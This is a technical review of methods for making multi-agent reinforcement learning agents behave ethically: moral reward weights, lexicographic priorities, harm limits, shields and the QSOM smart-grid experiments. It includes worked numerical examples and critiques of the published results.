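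A box for one apple required a weight of 2.2, and a box for 15 required 1.9. The weight doesn't rise or fall steadily with box size, so a designer can't safely reuse it in another version of a game. Calculating the weight took about an hour per version, compared with 24 hours to train the agents. The calculation was possible only because the researchers simplified the information each agent has about apples. It shows whether the agent has none, too few, exactly 10 or more than 10, but doesn't distinguish three from nine. This reduced the number of possible situations from more than 5 million to 18,432.

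The agents learned separately with Q-learning, over 60,000 episodes of 1,500 steps. The researchers then ran 50 simulations of 400 steps for each version. With individual rewards alone, the weaker agent failed to survive in 60% of the simulations. With the moral rewards added, both agents survived in every simulation, whatever the size of the box.

The stronger agent learned to gather enough for itself and then donate, while the weaker one took apples from the box until it had enough. In one run with the five-apple box, the stronger agent donated between steps 96 and 209, and the weaker one took apples between steps 97 and 181. Once the weaker agent had a surplus, it donated too.

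This is a clear success, but in an easy setting. About 40 apples grow in 400 steps on average, twice what the two agents need, so the game tests whether they share a surplus, not how they divide a shortage. The apples keep growing no matter how many the agents take, so neither agent can harm the other by exhausting the supply.

A larger box made the final shares more equal, mainly because the agents took longer to fill it. Part of that equality came from apples that went uneaten. Agents earn the moral reward for putting an apple in the box whether or not anyone needs it, so with the largest box they could leave up to 15 apples unused.

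### Five agents and a larger map

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues adapted the method to deep learning, which can handle much larger games. Their version of the game has five agents on a map of 16 by 32 squares, and each agent sees only a 9-by-9 area. Two agents are strong gatherers. The other three often fail to pick up an apple, which is then lost. Each agent needs 15 apples, and the box holds 10.

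Exact calculation is impractical at this size, so the researchers search for the weight by training agents repeatedly. They first train with a moral weight of 10, large enough to put the moral value first, and use the resulting behaviour as a reference. They then train with a weight of 0 and calculate, for each agent, the weight at which the two outcomes would be equally good:

w = (individual return at weight 0 − individual return in the reference) / (moral return in the reference − moral return at weight 0)

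Agent 5, one of the strong gatherers, needed the largest weight. Moral behaviour lowered its individual return by 39.3 points and raised its moral return by 15.6 points, so the weight had to be about 2.5. The researchers raised this slightly to 2.6 and trained the agents again. The new agents behaved much like the reference, so the search ended there. Otherwise, it would have continued with a higher weight.

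The table gives each agent's individual return, which leaves out moral rewards. Values closer to zero are better.

| Agent | Weight 0 | Weight 10 | Weight 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weak) | −498.9 | −319.9 | −294.1 |
| 2 (weak) | −499.5 | −335.4 | −323.5 |
| 3 (strong) | −92.8 | −138.0 | −124.6 |
| 4 (weak) | −498.6 | −265.3 | −262.0 |
| 5 (strong) | −125.3 | −164.7 | −138.0 |

At weight 0, at least one of the five agents died in every simulation. At weight 2.6, all five survived in every simulation, and no agent broke the norm against taking apples it did not need in 1,000 simulations of 500 steps. Compared with weight 0, the strong agents lost only 31.7 and 12.7 points, while each weak agent gained between 176 and 237.

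The results also support using a small weight. The strong agents earned about as much moral reward with a weight of 2.6 as with a weight of 10, but their individual returns were 13 and 27 points higher with the smaller weight.

Each donation earns 0.7 points, so the moral returns at weight 2.6 correspond to about 30 donated apples per episode from agent 3 and 23 from agent 5. The three weak agents need 45 apples between them, and the box was nearly always full at the end, which accounts for another 10. The weak agents therefore seem to have lived almost entirely on donations. They survived, but they would be in serious trouble if the strong agents left or stopped giving.

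This version loses the theoretical guarantee that trained agents will behave morally. The original proof requires a learning algorithm that reliably finds the best reply to the other agents, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues know of no deep learning algorithm that does. The weight of 2.6 is therefore only an estimate of the minimum.

The formula for the weight also compares a world where everyone behaves morally with one where nobody does. A Nash equilibrium depends instead on whether one agent could gain by misbehaving while the others keep donating. Retraining the agents at the new weight is a reasonable check, since agents that could easily gain by misbehaving would probably learn to do so. But the researchers report only one set of results for each weight, in one game.

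### Mistakes in the moral reward

Even the exact method enforces whatever moral reward the designer supplies. If that reward is wrong, the method calculates how strongly to push the agents towards the wrong behaviour. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend that an ethics expert oversee any real-world use.

Their own game comes close to the earlier problem of agents passing food back and forth for praise. Giving earns no praise when the donation box is full, but an agent that already has enough can take an apple out, for a penalty of 1, and put it back for praise of 0.7. This loses 0.3 points of moral reward, so the agents have no reason to do it. The researchers claim that the method would lead to the same behaviour if the praise were any other positive number, such as 2.34. That seems wrong under the published rules, because at 2.34, taking an apple out and putting it back would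 earn 1.34 points before discounting, and raising the moral weight would increase the gain.

Strictly speaking, the game has no ethical policy. The definition requires the best possible totals for penalties and praise at the same time, but an agent can collect the most praise only by breaking the norm against taking. The experiment worked because the researchers maximised the sum of the two, and because the penalty happened to be larger than the praise.

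The method also always ranks the moral value above the agent's own need, an assumption that *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes across this series of papers. In the Ethical Gathering Game, agents keep enough food for themselves only because they earn no praise for donating unless they have more than 10 apples. If every donation earned praise, a hungry agent would gain 0.82 points by giving away an apple it needed. Stenseke's praise-seeking agents similarly gave away food and went hungry. A designer who wants to protect each agent's basic need therefore has to write that protection into the moral reward.

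### When no moral policy is dominant

Theorem 1 applies only if every agent has a dominant moral policy. The researchers argue informally that their game meets this condition, since an agent should always gather until it has enough and then donate its surplus. But this only describes an aim, while a policy has to specify every move. Which apple the weaker agent should walk towards depends on which one the stronger agent is about to take, so no single policy is likely to be best in every case. If so, the theorem doesn't strictly cover even this small game, and the evidence that the method works there comes from the simulations.

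The problem is likely to be worse in larger settings. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that the original assumptions, including full knowledge of the environment and a best policy that doesn't depend on the other agents, hardly ever hold in more realistic environments. A designer can't easily check in advance whether such policies exist, because testing whether a Markov game has a dominant equilibrium is still an open problem.

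### Designing the environment or the agent

A designer could instead build agents that themselves put the moral reward first. In the Ethical Gathering Game, two such agents also survived, as the next section explains. But when they put their individual rewards first, only the stronger one survived. Someone who runs a shared system but doesn't build its agents cannot choose which reward they put first.

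The main argument for changing the environment is that if moral behaviour earns the most reward, even an agent that maximises only its reward should learn it. *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, 2025) aims to design environments that guide agents towards ethical behaviour whatever learning algorithm they use.

The argument assumes that the designer controls the rewards. In a simulation, the designer can change them by editing a formula. In a real neighbourhood, the owner of a building decides what its agent learns from and could leave out the moral reward. The designer would then have to use incentives the owner cares about, such as payments for shared energy and fines for taking too much.

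The designer would also need to know how much each owner values the resource. The weight of 2.6 works when an apple is worth 1 point to an agent. If an owner trained an agent to value each apple at 3 points, the agent would gain 1.82 points of moral reward by donating one but lose 3 points, so it would keep the apple. The weight would have to be above 4.29 for donating to bring an immediate net gain. An environment that works for any learning algorithm may therefore fail when an agent's goals differ from those the designer assumed. Owners would also have a reason to exaggerate how much they value the resource, since a higher weight means a larger reward for each unit given.

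Someone would have to fund these payments. At a weight of 2.6, the moral rewards in the five-agent game total about 97 points per episode, what the agents would earn by gathering 97 apples, but the agents move only about 53 apples into the box. Paying each agent only as much as it needs would be cheaper. In the two-agent game, the stronger agent needed a weight of only 1.6, but the researchers gave both agents 2.6 because they thought it unfair to pay different amounts for the same good deed.

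## Using priorities and limits instead of weights

With any finite moral weight, a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh a given harm. A designer who finds that unacceptable can give the moral value strict priority over the agent's own need, or set a limit on how much harm the agent may do. Software can also block forbidden actions before they take effect.

### Strict priority

In a lexicographic order, the second objective counts only among options that are equally good on the first, just as a dictionary looks at the second letter only when the first letters match. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a rule for learning this way. The agent keeps separate estimates of each action's long-term value, Q₁ for the moral value and Q₂ for its own need. To choose an action, it follows four steps:

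1. Start with every available action.
2. Find the highest Q₁, and drop every action that falls short of it by more than a small tolerance, τ.
3. Do the same with Q₂ among the actions that remain.
4. Pick at random from whatever is left.

Now and then the agent skips these steps and tries a random action, so that it keeps learning. Suppose an office's agent has three options for the next hour:

| Option | Q₁ (moral) | Q₂ (individual) | Sum at a moral weight of 1 |
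|---|---|---|---|
| Take 2 units | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Take 4 units | 9.95 | 5 | 14.95 |
| Take 8 units | 6 | 9 | 15 |

The weighted sum favours taking 8 units. With τ = 0.1, the lexicographic agent rules out that option and takes 4. With no tolerance, it would take only 2, giving up 3 points of individual value for 0.05 points of moral value. Learned values nearly always contain small errors, so without a tolerance the agent would often choose between actions based on those errors when the actions' true values are equal.

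Skalse and colleagues prove that a single agent in a finite environment will eventually learn a lexicographically optimal policy if τ is smaller than the smallest difference between two actions' values. This condition presumably applies only to actions whose values differ, because a tie would make the smallest difference zero, and ties are the cases the second objective is supposed to decide. A designer usually can't know the smallest difference in advance. With a larger τ, the agent may trade away some moral value, but its final moral return will fall short of the best possible by at most τ/(1 − γ), which is 1 point when τ is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The proof covers only the final policy, so the agent may do harm while it is learning.

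In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, however, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe the few earlier methods of this kind as heuristics without guarantees, and say that agents using them sometimes fail to reach their goal.

The designer also has to decide which kind of cost takes priority. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) ranks the largest single cost along a route above costs that are summed over the route. Applied to harm, this order would protect a neighbour from one terrible hour that might barely show in a yearly total. The calculation then has to keep track of the worst cost so far.

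### Ranked rewards in the Ethical Gathering Game

In a test of strict priority, the two agents in the Ethical Gathering Game learned through a lexicographic version of Q-learning, using the original rewards without a moral weight. When the moral reward came first, both agents always survived and the donation box filled up, but the stronger agent ended with about 5 fewer apples, on average, than under the computed weight of 2.6. When the individual reward came first, only the stronger agent survived, and neither agent used the box because donating means giving up an apple.

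The designers expected some loss because each agent used a single-agent method while another agent was also learning, and such agents are not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. Errors in the learned moral values may also have contributed, because under strict priority an agent will give up any number of apples for a tiny apparent moral advantage. Weighting gave the better result here, but calculating the weight required a full model of the game, which the ranked agents did not need.

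*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* objects on philosophical grounds that a fixed ranking gives moral considerations the same relative importance in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. Similarly, a rule that always puts neighbours' comfort ahead of an agent's own need may be suitable when the agent needs to warm an office, but not when a patient's ventilator is about to stop.

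### A limit on harm

In constrained learning, the agent pursues its own need as far as a limit on harm allows:

maximise Vᵢ(π) subject to Hᵢ(π) ≤ d

Vᵢ is agent i's expected individual return. Hᵢ is the expected harm it causes, measured against a baseline the designer chooses, and d is the most harm the designer will accept. A Markov game with such limits is called a constrained Markov game. Both Vᵢ and Hᵢ depend on the policies of all the agents, so a policy that stays within the limit when the other agents are considerate may exceed it when they are greedy.

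An agent with a harm limit of 1 has no reason to reduce its harm from 0.9 to 0, whereas a lexicographic agent would do so no matter how much worse off it became. The designer also has to choose d. Skalse and colleagues see strict priority as having an advantage here, because the designer does not need to know in advance how safe the agent can be.

To enforce the limit, many methods use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works like a moral weight that adjusts itself. The agent maximises Vᵢ − λ(Hᵢ − d), and after each round of training the algorithm updates the multiplier:

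λ ← max(0, λ + η(Hᵢ − d))

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. Too much harm raises it, and less harm than the limit allows lowers it.

Suppose d is 1, η is 0.6, and the agent has three possible policies. The greedy policy has an individual return of 10 and a harm of 4, the moderate one has a return of 8 and a harm of 2, and the careful one has a return of 5 and a harm of 0.5. The multiplier starts at 0.

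| Round | λ | Greedy: 10 − 4λ | Moderate: 8 − 2λ | Careful: 5 − 0.5λ | Harm of the best policy | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | **10** | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0 + 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | **4.4** | 4.1 | 2 | 1.8 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 | **3.8** | 0.5 | 2.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 2.1 |

The table leaves out the term λd, which is the same for all three policies. After the third round, the agent settles into a cycle of one moderate round for every two careful ones, and its harm averages exactly 1. If training stops after a moderate round, however, the resulting agent does twice the permitted harm.

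The limit also applies only on average, so an agent can meet it and still do serious harm on some days, as it can with weighted sums.

### A limit on unequal work

Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, used a self-adjusting multiplier to make agents share work more equally. They measured equality with the Jain index:

J = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ wᵢ²)

Here wᵢ is the number of task steps agent i has completed and n is the number of agents. The index J is 1 when all agents have completed the same number of steps. With three agents, it is 0.67 if they complete 4, 1 and 1 steps, and 0.33 if one agent completes every step. The limit requires J to stay at or above a chosen level.

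The experiment covered one task in a simulated hospital. Three agents had to fetch a board, place it under a patient, perform chest compressions, fetch a breathing mask and give rescue breaths, all within 50 time steps. The researchers trained each version five times and capped the adaptive multiplier at 20.

| Method | Task success | Average λ | Average Jain index | Episodes reported as meeting the limit |
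|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83% | 0 | 0.33 | – |
| Fixed penalty | 87% | 10 | 0.43 | – |
| Fixed penalty | 90% | 30 | 0.47 | – |
| Limit of 0.55 | 93% | 3.6 | 0.60 | 100% |
| Limit of 0.65 | 90% | 5.6 | 0.64 | 100% |
| Limit of 0.75 | 90% | 7.4 | 0.67 | 99% |
| Limit of 0.85 | 86% | 20.0 | 0.93 | 99% |

The strictest limit led agents to share work much more equally than the fixed penalties did, with little loss of task success. But the claim of almost perfect compliance is hard to accept as it stands, because the last two columns contradict each other. If 99% of episodes had reached 0.75, the average index could not be as low as 0.67, and if every episode had reached 0.65, the average could not be 0.64.

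At the strictest limit, the multiplier ended at its cap in all five runs. Ekpo and colleagues take high values as a sign that agents are breaking the limit during training. This may be partly because the algorithm checks the index throughout each episode. After the first completed step, one agent has done all the work, so the index starts at 0.33 however fairly the agents share the remaining work.

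The comparison also doesn't show why the method worked. The adaptive multiplier never went above 20, yet a fixed penalty of 30 achieved an index of only 0.47, so the method's success can't be explained by a stronger penalty. Raising the penalty gradually may have helped.

All the agents in this experiment shared one reward, and none had a need of its own. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that gain by leaving others without enough.

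### When there is not enough for everyone

A multiplier works only if some policy meets the limit. Suppose three agents each need 4 units of food a day, the store provides 8, and the designer allows each agent to fall at most 0.5 units short. The agents need 12 units between them, so their shortfalls add up to at least 4, but the limits allow a total of only 1.5.

Even if the agents share the food equally, each is 1.33 units short, which exceeds its limit by 0.83. With η = 0.6, each agent's multiplier rises by 0.5 every round. It reaches 50 after 100 rounds and keeps growing, even though the agents can't share the food any more equally. The penalty then far outweighs the individual reward, and training may become unstable. A cap stops the growth but leaves the limits unmet. Ekpo and colleagues' theoretical analysis excludes this case by assuming that some policy meets the limit with room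 to spare.

The designer could relax the limits to 1.34 units each, which an equal split satisfies, or rank the limits in order of priority. If one agent runs a clinic, its limit of 0.5 could come first, so it would get 3.5 units and the other two would share the remaining 4.5. Strict priority can handle a shortage without new limits because it selects the least harmful policy available, but someone still has to decide whether "least harmful" means the smallest total shortfall or the smallest shortfall for the worst-off agent.

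If a multiplier keeps rising, the limits may be impossible to meet, or the agents may have failed to learn a policy that meets them. Comparing total need with supply will often show which is true.

### Learning to follow ranked norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different methods follow a ranking of moral norms. The benchmark has 98 problems based on the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it. The agent has to reach a goal and can pull levers or push bystanders on the way. One ranking puts avoiding direct personal harm, such as pushing someone, above keeping the number of victims low.

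To score an agent, Rosen and colleagues turn the ranking back into weights. With two norms and a smallest meaningful difference of 0.01, the higher-ranked norm gets a weight of 200 and the lower-ranked one a weight of 1. An improvement of 0.01 on the higher-ranked norm is then worth 2 points, more than the agent could gain on the lower-ranked one.

The main results cover 14 combinations of a ranking and a type of problem. An agent trained on a weighted sum of task reward and moral cost scored highest in all 14. In 13 of them, an agent with a Lagrange multiplier did worse than one that moved at random. Another constrained method, CPO, beat the random agent in 12.

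Multipliers did poorly here, but the dilemmas may be part of the reason. In many trolley problems, somebody gets hurt whatever the agent does, so a limit set too low would be impossible to meet, as in the food shortage. CPO's better scores suggest that the choice of algorithm matters too. Rosen and colleagues didn't include a lexicographic learner, so the benchmark doesn't yet show whether learning directly from the ranking would work better.

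The benchmark also has only one learning agent, and the bystanders do not compete for anything or respond to that agent's policy. This setup can test whether an agent follows a ranking, but not whether several agents with the same ranking would share food well. Rosen and colleagues also acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent tragic dilemmas, where two conflicting norms are equally strong.

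### Blocking actions before they happen

Rankings and limits shape what an agent learns, but they don't stop it from doing harm while it is learning. A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions before they take effect. According to *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), any policy is safe under a shield, both during learning and afterwards.

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built a central shield for several agents:

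1. The designer writes a safety rule in formal logic, such as "two agents never occupy the same square", and supplies a rough model of the environment.
2. Software works out every situation from which the shield can keep the rule, whatever happens next.
3. At each step, the shield checks all the agents' actions together. If they would lead out of these situations, it substitutes a safe combination that changes as few agents' actions as possible.
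4. Each agent whose action the shield changed receives a penalty, which helps it learn what to avoid.

In one example, two robots stand next to each other in a row of squares. One chooses to stay and the other chooses to move into its square. The shield keeps the second robot where it is and gives it a penalty of 1.

The guarantee depends on the rule and the model. The model can be crude, but it must include everything that could lead to a violation. Computing a central shield also becomes exponentially harder as the number of agents grows, so ElSayed-Aly and colleagues developed a second version that uses several shields, each responsible for a few agents at a time.

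Some shields allow a small risk instead of forbidding any risk. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single agent crosses a grid containing lava, and the designer sets a risk threshold of 1% or 0.1%. The threshold determines how far the agent must stay from the lava.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes a similar method for norms, called a normative supervisor. The supervisor translates the norms and the facts of the current situation into logical rules, uses a theorem prover to work out which actions comply, and removes the rest. The logic is defeasible, which means one rule can override another. A designer could therefore forbid agents to take from a store that is running low but make an exception for an agent that would otherwise starve.

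Shields have trouble with shortages too. If the rule is that nobody may go more than 0.5 units short and there isn't enough food, no combination of actions is safe. Shields are also better suited to preventing harm than to getting agents to help, because they enforce rules about what must never happen. A shield can stop an office from emptying the store, but an agent would normally have to learn how to bring food to a neighbour.

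### Harm that agents cause together

Checking each agent separately takes much less computation than checking every combination of actions, but it can miss harm that no agent causes alone. Suppose a store holds 10 units and must keep at least 4 to replenish itself. Two households can each take 2 or 4. If only one household takes anything, at least 6 units remain, which is safe. Separate shields that ignore the other household would therefore allow both to take 4, leaving 2 in the store.

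A cautious shield would assume the other household might take 4, and allow its own household only 2. This keeps the store safe but leaves 2 units in it that someone could have used. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes this loss using an abstract example with the same structure. A central shield forbids the risky action only when both agents choose it, but cautious separate shields stop either agent from choosing it.

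Their solution is a contract in which each agent's shield enforces a promise that the others can rely on. If the first household's shield limits that household to 2 units, the second household's shield can safely allow 4. Before the agents use a contract, software checks that its promises together guarantee the safety rule. The agents then need no central controller while they act.

The method picks the safe contract with the highest total reward for the team. If the second household gets more comfort from each unit, the first may have to hold back every day. The contract protects the store, but the designer would need a separate fairness rule to make the households take turns.

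### Constraints on a goal that is not moral

Some designers add ethical constraints to an agent that already pursues an ordinary goal. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* questions whether the result can count as moral behaviour. Its example is a version of the video game Pac-Man, where the agent normally earns points for eating ghosts. Noothigattu and colleagues trained one policy to score points and another on demonstrations in which Pac-Man left the ghosts alone. A third component chose between the two policies at each step.

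The criticism of the Pac-Man agent is that it has no separate moral reward, which in reinforcement learning would normally be the standard needed to call an action morally right or wrong. The rewards behind its second policy mix game points with penalties for eating ghosts, so even a policy that follows them perfectly is not clearly the most moral one. Designs that keep moral rewards separate and put self-interest last are less open to this criticism, because the agent chooses, from among the moral policies, the one that best serves its own interests.

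The best reply is that a constraint can itself provide the standard, as long as the designer keeps it separate from the agent's goal. In constrained learning, Hᵢ measures harm regardless of the agent's reward, so anyone can check whether a policy's harm exceeds the limit d. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* accepts that norm-following agents have a clear criterion for moral behaviour if their designers stipulate that the norms are moral. The criticism therefore applies to designs that combine the reward and harm signals, and much less to constraints in general. However, a limit cannot rank two policies that both satisfy it, even if one does far less harm.

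The architecture in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* goes further, although it predates the criticism. Its agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge, where people may be in the way or fall into the water. A separate module uses the morally relevant facts to work out what the agent ought to do. If someone is on the bridge, the agent must not push them off, and a shield can enforce this. If someone is drowning, the agent must rescue them, and it has to learn how. A judge's feedback on particular cases teaches the agent which duty comes first when the two conflict.

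Such an agent still has an ordinary goal, but a person can trace its moral decisions to reasons instead of a blended score. In the experiments, the judge was a program following fixed rules and only one agent was learning, so the results don't show how well the approach would work when several agents compete for the same food.

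## Training the agents, and adapting them when values change or conflict

When several agents learn at once, each keeps changing the problem the others must solve. Suppose an office's agent learns to charge its battery at 3 a.m., when no other building is drawing much from the local plant. A second office's agent then learns the same thing, and together they take more than the plant produces. The first agent now gets a lower reward for the same action, even though its reward formula hasn't changed. This problem, known as non-stationarity, makes past experience unreliable. It also weakens proofs that a learning method will find the best policy, because they usually assume an environment whose rules stay fixed.

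An agent therefore has to discount old experience, but it is hard to choose how fast. If each new result makes up 60% of its estimate, older experience counts for 40% after one result and about 6% after three. The agent adapts quickly, but three unlucky nights can outweigh a sound lesson. If each new result makes up only 1%, older experience still counts for 37% after 100 nights, by which time the neighbours may have changed their habits again.

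The agents also have to learn which of them caused a shared result, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose 100 households are each rewarded with the average comfort of the group. If one household raises a neighbour's comfort by 0.1, the average rises by 0.001. But if the comfort of each of the other households varies independently by about 0.1 from hour to hour, the average moves by about 0.01 anyway. The agent that helped would need hundreds of attempts to detect that helping made a difference.

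Rewarding each agent only for its own result removes this noise but can leave everyone worse off. Chaput and colleagues give the example of two agents that reach a narrow bridge at once. Neither crosses, because each would lower its own reward by giving way. A difference reward avoids much of the noise while keeping the group's aim. It does not solve non-stationarity, since an agent's best action still depends on what the others will do next.

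### What each agent needs to know

In independent learning, each agent treats the others as part of the environment and learns from its own observations, actions and rewards. Chaput and colleagues' two algorithms, QSOM and QDSOM, work this way. So does DDPG, a deep learning method in which one neural network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how good they are.

MADDPG extends DDPG with centralised training and separate execution. Each agent has its own actor, but during training a central critic receives the observations, actions and rewards of all the agents. The critic's data therefore includes changes in a neighbour's behaviour, which would otherwise appear only as an unexplained drop in reward. After training, the designers freeze the networks, and each actor uses only its own agent's observations.

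The data the critic needs can be sensitive. In the smart grid, anyone who knows a household's comfort and consumption can often work out its need, and hourly needs may reveal when people are at home. The sharing stops when training ends, but agents that have to keep adapting never finish training, so they would have to share private data indefinitely. Chaput and colleagues chose independent learning for this reason.

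Independent learning doesn't keep everything private either. A central program needs every building's comfort level to calculate the smart grid's equity reward, even if the agents don't have access to those levels. In a very small group, the agents could also work out one another's comfort from the shared observations. For example, if there are only two buildings, the equity figure is 0.9 and one building's own comfort is 0.9, then the other's must be 0.6. With 26 buildings, no agent could deduce another's comfort exactly from the equity figure, but whoever runs the central program would still hold all the data.

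### How QSOM works

Q-learning uses a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. This is impractical in the smart grid because observations and actions are continuous. Even if an agent set only two of its six quantities, in steps of 1 Wh from 0 to 1,000, it would have just over a million actions to try.

QSOM uses self-organising maps to reduce the problem. A self-organising map is a grid of points, each storing a typical example of the data. When new data arrive, the algorithm finds the closest example and moves that example and its neighbours on the grid towards the new data. The examples gradually spread out to cover the situations that occur. In the experiments, each QSOM agent had a 12 × 12 map of situations and a 3 × 3 map of actions, so its table had 144 rows and 9 columns, for a total of 1,296 values.

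At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It finds the stored situation closest to its current observations, which gives it a row of the table.
2. It picks one of the nine stored actions, favouring those with higher values in that row.
3. It adds a little random noise to each of the six quantities and carries out the resulting action.
4. It receives a reward and new observations. If the reward plus the discounted value of the new situation is higher than the value in the table, it moves the stored action towards the noisy version.
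5. It updates the table, and moves the stored situations towards what it observed.

In the second step, the agent uses a Boltzmann rule. The probability of choosing action j in situation s is

P(j) = e^(Q(s, j)/τ) / Σₖ e^(Q(s, k)/τ)

where Q is the value in the table and τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. If three actions have values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and τ is 0.4, the agent chooses them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Chaput and colleagues print τ outside the exponents, where it would cancel out and have no effect. This is probably a misprint, since they tuned τ and settled on 0.4 for QSOM.

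The noise lets the agent discover actions not yet on its map. Suppose a stored action consumes 50% of the maximum and the noise raises this to 56%. If the result is better than expected, the agent moves the stored action a fifth of the way towards 56%, to 51.2%. This test can mislead the agent when others are learning too, since the result may be good only because the neighbours used less energy that hour.

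The table update also spreads each lesson to similar situations and actions:

Q(s, j) ← Q(s, j) + α · ψ(s) · ψ(j) · [r + γ max Q(s′, j′) − Q(s, j)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, which is 0.6 for QSOM. Each ψ is close to 1 for entries near the current situation or action on its map and close to 0 for distant ones. An agent that learns something about a cold Monday evening can therefore apply some of it to a cold Tuesday evening.

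Most learning methods reduce the learning rate and randomness over time so that the agent settles on a policy. QSOM keeps them constant so that the agent can still respond if needs, neighbours or moral values change. The drawback is that the agent never stops trying actions it has already found to be worse.

An agent's random exploration also disturbs the other agents. QSOM's noise setting is 0.06, on a scale where 1 is the most energy a building can transfer at once. If 0.06 is the standard deviation, a typical random change is 150 Wh for a household but 12,300 Wh for the school, nearly five times a household's largest transfer. If it is the variance, as the text suggests, typical changes are about four times as large.

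QDSOM replaces both maps with dynamic ones. In a dynamic map, the size of each adjustment depends on how far the new data are from the stored example, so familiar data change the map little and a sudden shift in the data changes it a lot. A setting called elasticity determines how strongly neighbouring examples move together. In theory, the dynamic maps make QDSOM better suited to a changing world.

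### Comparing the methods

Chaput and colleagues compared QSOM, QDSOM, DDPG and MADDPG in neighbourhoods of 26 and 100 buildings, with either average-day or full-year needs. They ran each combination of method, neighbourhood, needs and reward ten times. A run's score is the neighbourhood's average reward per step, with a maximum of 1, and includes the early steps, when the agents have barely learned anything.

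The table gives average scores for the hardest setting, with 100 buildings and a full year of needs. "One change" and "two changes" mean that the rewards changed once or twice during the run.

| Reward | QSOM | QDSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Avoiding over-consumption | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Weighted sum with comfort | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
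| Product with comfort | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| One change | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Two changes | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Across all four settings, QSOM scored significantly higher than MADDPG on every reward. It also beat DDPG in 20 of 24 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions involved over-consumption, where the two methods were about equally good. QSOM usually scored lower with 100 buildings than with 26, but the drop was small, which suggests that it can cope with larger neighbourhoods.

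This is weak evidence against centralised training in general. MADDPG's equity scores were just over half of DDPG's, although DDPG is the same kind of method without the shared data. With 100 buildings, the central critic has to process 1,700 observations and action settings at once, but MADDPG did almost as badly with 26 buildings, so the number of agents can't fully explain its low scores. MADDPG may have failed to train properly in this simulator. Chaput and colleagues didn't test the methods in any other environment, and acknowledge that QSOM's advantage may come from something specific to the smart grid.

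QDSOM did worse than QSOM even when the reward changed. Its best settings had more noise and a higher temperature, so it may have scored lower because it explored more. But when Chaput later replaced the reward formulas with judging agents that weigh arguments, QDSOM did better than QSOM in most of the experiments.

### When the reward changes

In the test with one change, agents received a reward for avoiding over-consumption during the first 2,000 steps, and then the average of that reward and the equity reward. The test with two changes also added a comfort reward at step 6,000, with all three rewards weighted equally. The changes were meant to imitate a society whose moral views shift over time.

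QSOM scored between 0.82 and 0.90 on these tests across the four settings, and DDPG between 0.71 and 0.82. In the hardest setting, QSOM's lead over DDPG was at most 0.05 when the reward stayed the same, but 0.08 with one change and 0.12 with two. This supports the claim that QSOM adapts better. Part of the reason could be that deep learning methods of this kind often relearn from stored experiences. MADDPG's memory held 50,000 of them, and unless the researchers cleared it after each change, agents would still have been learning from rewards based on the old values.

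The scores are weaker evidence of how well QSOM itself adapted, because each change added to the old aims without replacing any. Suppose every building consumed nothing for the whole run, so that all were equally cold, with comfort close to 0. They would score perfectly on both over-consumption and equity, so the first change wouldn't lower their score. After the second change, they would still score 0.67. In a run of 10,000 steps, they would average 0.87 without learning anything new, which is higher than QSOM's 0.83 in the hardest setting.

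A tougher test would reverse a value, for instance by rewarding agents for storing energy and later penalising them for it. It would also measure how many steps the agents took to recover and who went cold in the meantime, because an average over the run can hide a bad month after a change that residents would notice.

### Letting users settle dilemmas

Adapting to a new reward still leaves agents with one number to learn from, and that number can hide a conflict between values. *Chapter 4 Learning behaviours*, from Chaput's thesis, points out that an agent with a single reward can't recognise when two values pull in opposite directions. Suppose three actions score as follows:

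| Action | Inclusiveness | Affordability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent that learns only from the average has no reason to prefer helping the neighbours, saving money or doing a bit of both, and might as well choose at random. A resident would probably consider the choice important.

In *Chapter 6 Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, Chaput extends QSOM and QDSOM so that each agent keeps a separate score for every moral value. The agent first explores widely during a practice period, without trying to maximize reward. In the simplest version, it always picks the action it has tried least often. Otherwise, an action that looks good after one lucky attempt could create a false dilemma, and the agent would bother its user unnecessarily.

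During practice, each agent has several exploration profiles, each with its own maps and table. With four moral values, there are five profiles. Four each give a weight of 0.9 to a different value and about 0.033 to each of the others, and the fifth weights all the values equally. An agent uses these weights only to decide whether a noisy version of an action is an improvement, never to choose between moral values for the user.

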